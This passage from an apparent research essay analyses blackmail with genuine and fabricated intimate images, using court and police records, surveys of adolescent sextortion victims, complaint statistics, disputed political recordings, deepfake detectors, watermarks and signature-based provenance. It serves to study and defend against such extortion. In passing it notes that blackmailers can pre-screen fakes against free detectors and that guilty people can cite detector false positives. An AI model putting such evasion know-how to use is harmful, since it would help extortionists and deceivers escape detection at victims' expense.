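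İnce's voters could also leave him easily. DW's *Turkey election candidate drops out, putting Erdogan at risk* (2023) reports a survey by the polling firm Metropoll in which 49% of his supporters said they would switch to Kılıçdaroğlu and 22% to Erdoğan. A voter with another acceptable candidate doesn't need to be sure that a tape is genuine before switching. A small doubt about the candidate, or embarrassment, may be enough. The experiments on denial, by contrast, asked people about one politician at a time and offered no alternative.

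İnce did not have time to wait for an investigation either. If the footage came from a pornographic site, the original would have helped him as much as Wong Chen's e-mail helped Rafizi. But DFRLab still described the tape's authenticity as unverified more than three weeks after the election. A court later rejected the prosecutors' indictment for lack of evidence, according to Turkish Minute's *Court rejects indictment on ‘sex tape’ scandal*. İnce blamed the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, Kılıçdaroğlu blamed Russia, and an exiled journalist whom the prosecutors had charged blamed Erdoğan's government, but none of these accusations has been confirmed.

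### Officials who pay

The İnce case became known because someone published the tapes, and the campaigns in Singapore and Malaysia because recipients refused to pay. Officials who pay rarely say so, so police figures can greatly understate how often blackmail succeeds. Suppose blackmailers threaten 1,000 officials and 5% of them pay. If a fifth of those who refuse go to the police but only one of the 50 payers does, the police will have 191 reports, only one of which involves a payment. They would calculate a success rate of about 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

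Court records can include payments that nobody reported, because investigators can find them. Journalists at The Paper, Sixth Tone's sister publication, analysed 70 Chinese court cases from 2009 to 2016, most of which involved doctored sexual photographs. The blackmailers threatened 331 people, mostly senior officials in government or state-owned companies. The table compares those cases with the recent campaigns.

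| Evidence | People threatened | Known to have paid | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to Singapore police, spring 2024 | more than 170 | 1 | under 1% |
| Reports from Singapore agencies, November 2024 | more than 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Hong Kong police count, November–December 2024 | more than 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Chinese court cases, 2009–2016 | 331 | 78 | 24% |

The true share of targets who paid in the recent campaigns is unlikely to be as high as 24%, because police probably pursue a gang harder once it has taken money, and people who threw their letters away may never have appeared in a court file. A target may also pay without giving in. The president of a district court told The Paper that he had sent 520,000 yuan to create evidence. Results varied greatly between blackmailers, and one man who threatened 27 officials in 2012 got money from only one.

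Chen reported in *Photoshop experts wanted* that many Chinese officials paid over faked pictures because they feared that publication would prompt an investigation. An official who had taken bribes might know that the photograph was false and still fear what investigators would find in his bank account. The threat could therefore work even if the blackmailer knew nothing about the bribes. A search for corroborating evidence, which helps an innocent target, would have put this official at risk of exposure.

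Such a business can survive even if very few targets pay. One Shuangfeng gang posted more than 210 letters over about two years and received 255,000 yuan, according to Shanghai Daily's *8 accused of using fake porn to extort 4.5m yuan*. That is about 1,200 yuan per letter. If each payer gave about 169,000 yuan, the average among payers in the court cases, only one or two people paid. If each gave 23,000 yuan, as the one payer among the 27 officials did, about 11 people paid. These estimates imply that roughly 1% to 5% of the letters succeeded.

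Sending a letter costs far less than that. In December 2025, Chinese police arrested five people over another extortion campaign that used doctored photographs. Two of them had posted more than 1,200 letters for a little over 4,000 yuan in commission and expenses, or about three yuan a letter, according to Huanqiu's *用PS合成不雅照片,跨省寄信1200余封敲诈,5人被抓*. At that rate, a single payment of 23,000 yuan would cover nearly 7,000 letters. A campaign can fail with almost every recipient and still be worth repeating, which supports the reach hypothesis.

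Counts of money lost also exclude cases where officials give blackmailers something other than money. Lei Zhengfu, a district party secretary in the Chinese city of Chongqing, lost his post in 2012 after a genuine video of him having sex with an 18-year-old woman spread online. The woman later said a contractor had paid her to blackmail him into approving a building project, according to Time. In February 2008, after she and another blackmailer demanded money, Lei asked a businessman to lend her 3 million yuan, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chongqing Sex Tape Party Secretary Gets 13 Years*. He then kept his post for more than four years, until a journalist published the video.

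## Surveys and complaint records of private victims

Police rarely hear from officials who pay blackmailers. Surveys partly solve this problem for private victims, because researchers can ask everyone in a sample whether anyone has threatened them and how they responded. Agencies that collect complaints record many more cases, but only those that someone reports or a platform notices. Both sources show that threats with fabricated material are now fairly common, but not yet whether victims give in to a fake less often than to a genuine image.

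### Threats with no material behind them

One common form of sextortion needs no images. The blackmailer e-mails millions of strangers, claims to have filmed them through their webcams while they watched pornography, and demands payment in Bitcoin. Some of the e-mails quote one of the recipient's real passwords as proof. Researchers checked a sample of these passwords and found that about half had already appeared in public data leaks.

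In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) worked out what these bluffs earn. They took 4.34 million sextortion e-mails that a security company's spam filter had caught, mostly in late 2018 and early 2019, and looked up the Bitcoin addresses from those e-mails in public transaction records. Only 245 of the 12,533 addresses had received any money. After adding other addresses that the same people seemed to control and removing transfers that didn't look like payments from victims, they counted between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth about $1.3 million in total, or roughly $577 each. They estimated that sending the e-mails through a rented network of hijacked computers would have cost $110,000.

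The study can't show what share of recipients paid. None of the 4.34 million e-mails reached anyone, so the payers must have received other e-mails with the same payment addresses, and nobody knows how many of those were sent. The assumed rent of $10,000 a month would buy 100 million e-mails. If the blackmailers sent that many, about one e-mail in 470,000 led to a payment.

The payment formula gives a rough estimate of how much a fabricated image would add to a webcam bluff. The recipient of a bluff doesn't know whether the recording exists, but if it does, it is genuine and his contacts will probably believe it. In the earlier examples, a target would pay up to 38.2 to suppress genuine material that would be shown to a trusting audience. If he thinks there is only a 5% chance that the recording exists, he would pay up to 1.9. A blackmailer who attaches a fake proves that he has something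 to publish, even if the target has never owned a webcam, though the target can hope that people won't believe it. In the earlier examples, a target would pay up to 14.8 to suppress a fake. On these numbers, the fake is the stronger threat if the target puts the chance that the webcam recording exists below about 39%.

A fake costs more than a bluff, however, because the blackmailer needs a photograph of each target. At the assumed rent, a bluff costs a hundredth of a cent, so one payment of $577 covers 5.77 million of them. If a personal fake cost ten cents to make and send, the same payment would cover only 5,770. To break even, the blackmailer would need a thousand times as large a share of targets to pay.

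### What young people report in surveys

Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024 for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They asked whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate image unless the respondent met a demand. Of the 220 who said yes, 41.4% said the material had been digitally manipulated, or nearly 5% of everyone surveyed.

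The American child-protection organisation Thorn asked a similar question that autumn, and explicitly included fake images. According to its report *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), 24% of respondents had received such a threat before they turned 18. Of these 285 victims, 13% said someone had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them, about 3% of the whole sample, and 23% said someone had used a picture of another person and claimed it showed the victim. Victims could choose several answers, so the two groups may overlap.

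| | Australia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 1,953 people aged 16–18 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 |
| Have received a threat | 11.3% | 24% (before age 18) |
| *Among those threatened:* | | |
| Material not genuine, or altered | 41.4% digitally manipulated | 13% deepfake, 23% another person's picture |
| Blackmailer demanded money or valuables | 50.5% | 22% (money only) |
| Victim paid | 9.1% | 7% (money only) |
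| Victim sent more intimate images | 15.5% | 18% |

The share of manipulated material differs between the surveys partly because the questions differed. An Australian respondent whose real nude photograph had been edited could have answered yes to the question about manipulation, whereas Thorn asked about AI. Passing off another person's picture as the victim's needs no software, and victims in Thorn's survey reported it more often than deepfakes. A 13-year-old girl described a bully who had told people at school that a naked picture was of her.

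The totals are also uncertain. Both surveys recruited people online, and Wolbers and colleagues used panels of volunteers who receive rewards for answering. In Thorn's 2023 survey, 6% of minors aged 9 to 17 reported a threat, compared with 20% of those aged 13 to 17 a year later. Thorn thinks threats have become more common, but also that it got more answers by asking about them near the start of the survey instead of the end. A real increase of that size in one year seems unlikely.

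The Australian figures give some support to the reach hypothesis. Among adolescents who had shared intimate material, 25.1% had received a threat, compared with 6.1% of those who had never shared any. These rates imply that roughly two in five victims had not shared an intimate image. Fabrication may not account for all of these cases, since some blackmailers may have secretly recorded their victims or bluffed. But not sharing intimate images isn't complete protection, and Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* makes the same point about fabricated images.

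Most victims who gave in did not send money. In Australia, 44 of the 220 complied in some way, but only 20 sent money, a gift card or something else of financial value, and 13 of those sent $50 or less. The most common form of compliance there was sending images. A blackmailer who obtains a genuine nude by threatening to publish a fake one can make the next demand with an image that can't be dismissed as a forgery. The surveys can't show how often this happens.

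### What complaint records count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from anyone who says they were the victim of an online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, about 64,000 of which included an age.

| Age | Sextortion complaints | Average reported loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
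| Under 20 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $2,433 |

The averages include people who lost nothing, and a few very large losses could account for much of the rise with age. The averages also count only money, so a teenager who sends a blackmailer nude pictures but no money is counted as having lost nothing.

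In 2025, the FBI tagged 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints, or 2%, as mentioning AI. The tag is a poor measure of fabricated material, because a complainant who mentions AI may mean that a chatbot wrote the threat, and someone threatened with a convincing fake may not mention AI. Extortion also includes threats of violence and prosecution. The average loss was $1,667 in complaints that mentioned AI and $1,374 in all extortion complaints. These averages give no sign that AI makes extortion less profitable, but they are weak evidence about threats that use fake images.

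Technology companies and members of the public report the sexual exploitation of children to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Most of these reports came from companies, so the increase reflects how much companies detect and report as well as how much blackmail occurs. A law passed in 2024 requires companies to report the online enticement of children, the category that includes sextortion.

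NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* separately counts 1.5 million reports involving generative AI, but most fall into two groups, neither of which is a count of threats. Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million after checking data used to train AI models, and about 182,000 others involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline run Report Remove, a British helpline for children whose nude images have spread, or might spread, online. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, and analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of them (IWF, *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'*, 2026). More than a third of the confirmed reports involved sextortion. Boys made 98% of the sextortion reports (The Independent, *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals*, 2026).

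The helpline is receiving more reports of suspected fakes. Children said an image of them had been faked or manipulated in 397 reports in 2025 and in 420 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These figures include ordinary photo editing and cover images whether or not anyone made a demand, so some of the children may have been bullied by classmates who wanted nothing from them.

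### Do victims give in less often to fakes?

To answer this, researchers would need to compare victims threatened with genuine images to those threatened with fabricated ones. Wolbers and colleagues could make a rough comparison, because they asked whether the material was manipulated and whether the victim complied, but neither they nor Thorn published one.

The Australian results allow an indirect test of whether fakes are less effective than genuine material. Victims who had met the blackmailer only online were more likely to report manipulated material than victims who knew the blackmailer in person (47.2% against 32.0%), yet almost the same share of each group complied (19.7% and 20.0%). If fakes were much less effective, the online group should have complied less often, unless blackmailers met online were more frightening in other ways.

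This test is very weak, though. Suppose that manipulated material never worked, so everyone in the second group who complied did so over genuine images. At the same rate of success with genuine images, about 22 of the 142 victims of online strangers would have complied, but 28 did. A difference of six people could easily be chance, so these data can't rule out that fakes always fail.

The blackmailers' own methods are better evidence that genuine images still have an advantage. NCMEC reports that in many financial sextortion cases, an offender uses a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then immediately demands money. This takes time, and many boys presumably don't reply. If a fake made from the boy's profile picture worked just as well, a gang could skip the conversation. Perhaps gangs haven't yet changed their methods, or need the conversation to find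 out whom the boy knows. But a genuine picture comes with a record of the boy sending it, which makes a denial much harder. He also knows the picture is real, and may blame himself for the threat.

The continued growth of financial sextortion is some evidence against the doubt hypothesis. If teenagers expected to be able to dismiss genuine pictures as deepfakes, those pictures should become less useful to blackmailers. But reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC have risen every year since 2022, although changes in reporting may hide some decline in how well the threats work.

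### Why private targets may give in

One in five of the Australian victims complied, while under 1% of the people who reported letters to Singapore's police were known to have paid. Much of that gap probably comes from how the cases were counted, but there are also reasons to expect a real difference.

The officials in Singapore and Malaysia could directly address the public, whom the blackmailer was threatening to reach, and could show that colleagues had received the same picture with different faces. A schoolgirl has to tell her classmates herself that they may receive a nude picture of her. If someone made it from her own photographs, there won't be a matching copy with another face to help show that it is fake. Her best defence may be a teacher or parent whom others trust, but she has to tell that person first. In Thorn's survey, only 23% of victims told their parents, and 16% told nobody.

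Victims may have very little time to respond. Of the Australian victims, 45.9% received the threat within a day of first contact with the blackmailer, as did 62.2% of the young men. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios, for *AI's darkest turn* (2025), that the blackmail of children had become much faster since late 2023, and that exchanges before then had lasted days or even years. A victim who must decide the same day can't find out whether her friends would believe a denial or wait for a platform to investigate.

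Victims' responses also vary with age. *Impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (2025) attributes children's vulnerability partly to the time they spend online, their greater tolerance of risk and their lower maturity. Thorn's figures fit this explanation. Among victims who were 12 or younger at the time, 23% received a demand for money and 11% paid. Among those aged 16 or 17, 29% received a demand but only 4% paid. The younger victims were also more than twice as likely to send further sexual images (25% against 11%). The youngest group had only 49 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the older teenagers complied less often on both measures.

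The amount a victim pays can greatly understate the harm. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after financial sextortion. These deaths show that a frightened teenager can be far from the calm target the payment formula assumes. They are not evidence about fabricated pictures, because the cases NCMEC describes as typical began with a genuine one. NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely stops the blackmail.

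### Threats from people the victim knows

Private victims often know the blackmailer. In Thorn's survey, 36% did, and about half of those said it was a current or former romantic partner. Victims said the blackmailer had carried out the threat by distributing images or personal information in 24% of cases where they knew the person offline, compared with 6% where they knew the person only online.

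These percentages are a rough substitute for r0, the chance of release after a refusal, which the earlier examples set at 0.5. If payment always prevented release and the losses were the same as before, a target would pay up to 5.7 to suppress a genuine recording held by a stranger, but up to 8.9 to suppress a fake held by someone she knows. The calculation does not separate victims who complied from victims who refused, and some victims may never learn that an image has spread. Even so, it suggests that who holds the material can matter more than whether it is genuine, since someone like a resentful classmate knows whom to send it to.

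### Communities that punish an accusation

Whether a picture is compromising depends on who sees it. Three of the Australian victims said the blackmailer had threatened them with a picture of them without a religious garment. Most Australians would see nothing wrong with such a picture, but the victim's family might.

A sexual image can also reveal a victim's sexuality. A picture of a gay teenager with another boy, even a fabricated one, may out him to relatives who did not know. He can truthfully say that the picture is fake, but he may still be unable to answer honestly if they ask whether he is gay. In Thorn's survey, 36% of LGBTQ+ teenagers had received a threat, twice the share among other teenagers. Among LGBTQ+ victims of all ages, 26% knew of a threat that the blackmailer had carried out, compared with 13% of other victims.

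The danger is greatest where relatives may attack a woman because of a rumour about her. Iraq's 1969 penal code, for example, allows a lighter sentence for crimes committed with honourable motives, which can benefit men who kill female relatives. A woman there may not get the chance to prove an image is fake. Even relatives who believe her may think the family has been disgraced because others have seen the image.

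In the model, this makes the loss from a disbelieved image (h) nearly as large as the loss from a believed one (H). If H is 100 and h is 90, a fabricated image with a 30% chance of being believed is worth up to 37.2 to the blackmailer, almost as much as a genuine recording shown to a trusting audience. Better detection would hardly help this target, because most of the harm doesn't depend on whether people believe the image. She needs the image kept from her family, or a safe place to go if they see it.

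### Laws on threats with fabricated images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, or to threaten to do so in order to intimidate, coerce or extort. It covers both authentic images and fabricated ones, which it calls digital forgeries. The maximum sentence for a threat against an adult is two years if the image is authentic and 18 months if it is a forgery. For a threat against a minor, the maximums are three years and 30 months, respectively.

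The act counts an image as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one. A threat to publish a crude fake may therefore fall outside the act. Someone who demands money may still be guilty under older extortion laws.

Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This should limit how far an image spreads, but a whole school can still see it before the deadline.

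In English law, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, makes it an offence to threaten to share an image that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists, so the offence can cover a blackmailer who falsely claims to have webcam footage as well as one who threatens to share a deepfake.

The law has gaps where the demand or the image is unusual. Blackmail requires the offender to seek a gain, or intend a loss, in money or other property, so a demand for nude pictures may not qualify. The offence of threatening to share intimate images covers that demand, but only if the image used for the threat is itself intimate. A picture of a woman without her headscarf doesn't meet that condition. A man who threatens to send such a picture to her family unless she sends him nude ones might therefore commit neither offence,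 and prosecutors would have to charge him with something else, such as harassment.

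## Denials of genuine recordings in politics and court, and how they are settled

When a politician or defendant says a recording is fake, police, journalists or judges sometimes examine it and reach a finding, whereas a schoolgirl who tells her classmates that a picture of her is fake will probably never have an official finding to show them. Even a finding may not settle what people most want to know, which is often who is in the video.

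### Sex videos in Brazil and Malaysia

On 23 October 2018, five days before the run-off for governor of São Paulo, a video spread online that seemed to show one of the two candidates, João Doria, in bed with several women. The video showed Doria urging people in a speech to respect their families, then cut to the bedroom scene. Doria denied the accusation in a video of his own, with his arms around his wife. He said the footage was fake and called for legal action, Congresso em Foco (2018) reported.

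Nobody has settled whether the video was genuine. Penido (2024), in *O inquietante e o obsceno no escândalo midiático orgia de João Doria*, writes that many professional and amateur examiners have confirmed or contested its authenticity. He argues that it affected people through shock and mockery whether or not it was true, and many of the posts he collected simply made fun of Doria. This harm is h in the payment formula, the loss when the audience doesn't believe the material. Doria won anyway, with just under 52% of the vote. Searches for the video rose again in 2022, so a released recording can attract attention again long after the election it was meant to influence.

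In June 2019, clips of two men in bed circulated in Malaysia. A party youth leader, Haziq Aziz, said he was one of the men and that the other was the economic affairs minister, Mohamed Azmin Ali. Azmin denied being the man in the video and called it a plot to destroy his career. Others suggested the video was a deepfake. Free Malaysia Today's *Digital forensics experts not convinced that gay sex videos are fake* (2019) quotes Kevin Nguyen, a verification specialist at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, who tested three clips and found no sign of manipulation at the six points he checked.

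In July, the national police chief said that a government cybersecurity agency thought the video was very probably authentic, but that facial recognition could not link it to the minister, according to Malaysiakini's *IGP* (2019). Amy Chew of the South China Morning Post reported that police blamed an unnamed party leader, who they said had paid hundreds of thousands of ringgit to have the video made and distributed. American experts later confirmed the agency's findings, and the attorney-general brought no charges, according to The Edge Markets. The video's resolution was too low to identify the men.

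The Malaysian footage was therefore genuine as far as examiners could tell, but whether it showed Azmin remains unsettled. The video can harm him fully only if viewers believe both that it is genuine and that he is the man in it. He could deny being the man without mentioning AI, as people caught on blurred film did long before deepfakes. Azmin stayed in the cabinet, and a new government promoted him in March 2020.

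### Two American investigations

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of using deepfakes to harass girls from her daughter's cheerleading programme. One of the supposed fakes was a video of a girl vaping. Reporters called Spone the "deepfake cheer mom", and the story spread worldwide. But the claim was based on an investigator's "naked eye" observations, Daily Dot reported, and prosecutors later backed away from it.

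The videos and photographs Spone sent were real, according to Gizmodo. A jury still convicted her of harassment over the anonymous messages, and she received three years' probation. She sued the officials for defamation. Sworn statements from a cheerleader and a parent appear to support her claim that investigators knew the vaping video was authentic. In March 2025, a federal appeals court partly upheld the dismissal of her suit, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit Says Lower Court Didn’t Err In Dismissing Deepfake Suit* (2025).

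People often mistake real videos for fakes. Volunteers in the *DF26* experiment mistook about a quarter of real clips for fakes, and they had no suspect in mind. This mistake usually helps the person in the recording and hurts whoever released it, so someone caught on genuine video can benefit without lying.

People in Baltimore County, Maryland, made the opposite mistake in January 2024, when they believed a fake recording in which a high-school principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert said the voice wasn't his, but he received threats and had to stay away from the school. In April, police arrested the school's athletic director, whom Eiswert had been investigating over school money. Forensic experts had found signs of AI in the recording, and investigators had linked the athletic director to the e-mail account that first sent it.

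Nobody demanded anything of Eiswert, so this was a smear, but it is still useful evidence about the position of an innocent target. He told the truth at once, and police needed about three months and access to account records to back him up. A blackmail victim with only hours to respond can't count on being cleared in time.

### Denial and disbelief in Sudan

In the summer of 2023, someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a "joint public statement" calling it AI-generated and pointing out that anyone could find samples of the speakers' voices. Investigations later showed that the recording was authentic.

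Among 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's denial on X, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% accepted it, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. One commenter thought AI could not yet fake the satellite-navigation voice in the background or the two people talking over each other. Others said they had long known what Ardol was like, or told him to stand by his words. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a man whom many people already suspect gains little from general doubt about recordings. However, the most-liked replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and a guilty politician who tried the same denial now could more easily argue that software can fake background noise.

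Genuine footage of the militia leader Hemedti was much less successful at convincing people, although he wanted them to believe it. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and that videos of him alive were fakes. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the story, and 47.4% either disbelieved the video or weren't sure. Many of them presumably hoped that he was dead.

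In one fabricated recording, the army's commander, al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians and the occupation of their homes. Some commenters believed the recording was real but defended the orders. Even with a perfect fake, a blackmailer would have had little leverage over al-Burhan by threatening to expose him to these supporters.

### How often disputed recordings are genuine

In September 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. The video was genuine, and a White House official had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump said it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. The episode shows that a powerful person had thought of this tactic, but it can't show whether the tactic works, because the video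 did him no harm.

The human-rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. In a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, WITNESS (2026) stated that about a third of the cases it had analysed involved authentic material falsely labelled as AI. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, describes three disputed audio recordings. One, in which a politician called a voter gullible and encouraged others to lie to them, proved to be real. Another, which a politician had dismissed as AI, was also real. The experts could not determine whether the third, in which a military leader called over a walkie-talkie for civilians to be bombed, was genuine.

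A third isn't an estimate of how many recordings in general are genuine, because journalists send WITNESS the cases they can't resolve themselves, mostly about politics and war. The figure also includes honest mistakes, not just lies. Very few private victims of sextortion would ask such a group for help, and the share of genuine material in their cases could be quite different.

Wojciak and anlen (2025) say in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that mislabelling of authentic material is rising even faster than AI manipulation. Both work at WITNESS and see many cases, but they give no yearly counts to support this. They also find it far harder to show that a recording is authentic than that it is fake. An examiner can expose a fake by finding one impossible shadow, but before vouching for a recording has to consider every way someone might have fabricated it.

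### Evidence from outside the recording

Closer visual inspection settled few of these disputes. Account records helped identify the forger in Baltimore, and White House staff knew who had thrown the bag. In a Bolivian case that Wojciak and anlen describe, a native Spanish-speaking linguist recognised speech rhythms and grammar that helped confirm a recording of former president Evo Morales. In another, experts made an AI imitation of the businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with the disputed audio. That method needs plenty of authentic speech, which investigators may not have for a private person.

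War crimes investigators look for the same kind of support on a larger scale. They compare a video with satellite images, the weather that day, the position of the sun and what witnesses remember. Each comparison could contradict the recording, so a video that passes several of them is hard to dismiss. When a blackmailer films or fakes a scene in an ordinary bedroom, an investigator has hardly anything to compare it with.

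Corroboration can also reveal a misleading edit. During India's 2024 election, someone cut a genuine speech by a senior minister so that he seemed to say the opposite of what he had said. Because the sound and picture were real, a test for AI would not have exposed the edit, but the full speech showed what he had said. The target of a misleading clip from a private conversation can respond in the same way only if someone kept the whole recording.

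### Detectors and their errors

Software detectors look for patterns that image generators tend to leave. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three freely available detectors on 4,000 images. Half came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which appeared after all three detectors had finished training. The other half were photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

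| Rule for calling an image AI-generated | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detector | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Second detector | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Third detector | 7.5% | under 0.1% |
| At least one of the three | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two of the three | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removes most false alarms, because the detectors tend to misjudge different photographs. For an employer who starts at q = 0.53, q falls to about 0.03 if two detectors flag the image, which almost meets the target. Otherwise, q rises to about 0.78. But the rule misses three fakes in ten, and an innocent person shown in one of those fakes is worse off than if nobody had run the test.

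These figures apply only if the blackmailer sends his fakes without testing them. He can run the same free detectors first and send only the fakes that pass. The employer would then learn nothing from a clean result, but, not knowing he had tested the image, she might still think it more likely to be real.

A guilty target can exploit detectors that wrongly label real photographs as AI-generated. At least one of Ali's three detectors did so for about one real photograph in five, so a minister who tries all three on a genuine photograph has roughly a 20% chance of getting a false result, and can publish that result alone. The chance was 28% with five detection methods on a smaller set of 400 images.

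Real cases are probably harder than this test. The test photographs were all more than a decade old, taken before phones used AI to sharpen and brighten pictures, as many now do. WITNESS often receives compressed copies, or recordings of a recording playing on another device. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as court evidence against protesters, and experts found that the "manipulation" consisted of blurred areas and a red circle added to point something out.

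Some generators instead add an invisible watermark to everything they produce. Ali checked 200 of the GPT-Image-2 images and 200 of the real photographs for OpenAI's watermark and found it in 36 of the AI images and none of the photographs. All 36 dated from 25 April 2026 or later, and about two thirds of the AI images from that period had the watermark. A watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but a missing one is little evidence that an image is real, because a blackmailer can use a generator that doesn't add one.

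### How a digital signature works

A provenance record marks genuine files instead of looking for fake ones. It depends on a digital signature. The camera or program first reduces the file to a short number, called its fingerprint, which changes completely if even one pixel changes. It then creates the signature by combining the fingerprint with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the secret key.

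An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. The fingerprint is 5, the secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The signer multiplies seven 5s together, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone can multiply three 14s together, which gives 2,744, and divide by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the fingerprint. If someone had altered the file, its fingerprint would be different and would not match this remainder.

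With numbers this small, a forger could easily work out the secret key. The method, called RSA, is secure only if the number used instead of 33 is too large for anyone to split into its two prime factors. A common choice has 617 digits.

The signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene was real. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, makes this point about C2PA, the main technical standard for provenance records. A valid record shows that nobody has altered the statements attached to the file, but the signer might be dishonest or the camera compromised. A forger could also point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake.

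Provenance records are also easy to lose. X strips C2PA data from uploaded images, so all of Ali's AI images had lost it, and WhatsApp removes it by default. In most material today, a missing record is therefore not a sign of forgery. Dashti would treat it as neutral, particularly for old footage or footage from a war zone.

### E-mail signatures and leaked messages

Hundreds of millions of people send emails, including compromising ones, that are digitally signed without their knowledge. Most large mail providers use a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) to combat spam and forged senders. The sending server signs the text of each message and details such as the sender and subject, and the receiving server checks the signature on arrival using a key the provider publishes. The signature stays in the message's hidden header for as long as anyone keeps the message.

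A stolen e-mail can carry proof that it is real in the form of a DKIM signature, which the sender's mail server adds. In October 2016, WikiLeaks published e-mails from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In one, Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, appeared to pass on a debate question in advance. She suggested that the e-mails had been doctored. The security researcher Robert Graham checked the message's DKIM signature and found it valid, a result that did not depend on trusting WikiLeaks or the hackers.

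Signatures rarely cover everything in a leak. In 2022, the *Washington Post* asked two experts to examine a copy of data said to come from a laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son. They verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 e-mails. The rest could also be genuine, since many messages carry no usable signature, but an outsider could not rule out that someone had added or changed them.

DKIM shows that a provider's server sent the message from a certain account, but not who typed it. To deny writing it, the account's owner has to make the awkward claim that someone else used his account at a time when he may well have been answering other messages from it.

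### What happens when most genuine recordings carry signatures

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a small model of how signatures affect trust in recordings that don't have them. It considers an unsigned political recording that a detector hasn't flagged. Let p be the share of recordings in circulation that are fabricated and c the share of genuine ones that carry a signature. The detector catches a share d of the fakes and wrongly flags a share a of the genuine recordings. The probability that the recording is genuine is then

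(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − a) + p(1 − d)]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 recordings are fabricated, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs their recordings, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has a 96% chance of being genuine. If people sign 90% of the genuine recordings, only 70 genuine ones remain unsigned. About 66 of those pass, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes has a 69% chance of being genuine.

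The table shows this probability for two detectors when 30% of recordings are fabricated.

| Genuine recordings that carry a signature | Detector catches 70% of fakes | Detector catches 90% of fakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 96% |
| Half | 79% | 92% |
| 90% | 42% | 69% |

Signing has less effect when fewer recordings are fake. If 10% of recordings are fabricated and nobody signs, an unsigned recording is still 97% credible even with the weaker detector. In the table, the liar's dividend (100% minus credibility) for unsigned recordings rises from 4% to 31% with the better detector as signing spreads, while it stays at zero for signed recordings.

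In the model, whether a recording is signed is independent of what it shows. That assumption is reasonable for rally speeches but poor for kompromat, since a person who secretly films a minister may not want a signature that could lead back to the camera. If people sign 90% of ordinary recordings but only 10% of secret ones, then c is 0.1 for secret recordings, and the credibility of an unsigned one with the better detector is about 95%. An audience that reasons from ordinary recordings would put it at 69%, and guilty people would benefit from that unwarranted doubt.

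The share of fakes also varies with the subject. If nine in ten sexual images of public figures were fabricated, an unsigned one that passed the better detector would have a credibility of only 51%, even if nobody signed anything. According to the book, most voters also don't revise their beliefs in this orderly way. Many use the possibility of a fake as permission to reject what they dislike, as Hemedti's enemies did.

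### Authentication and the price of silence

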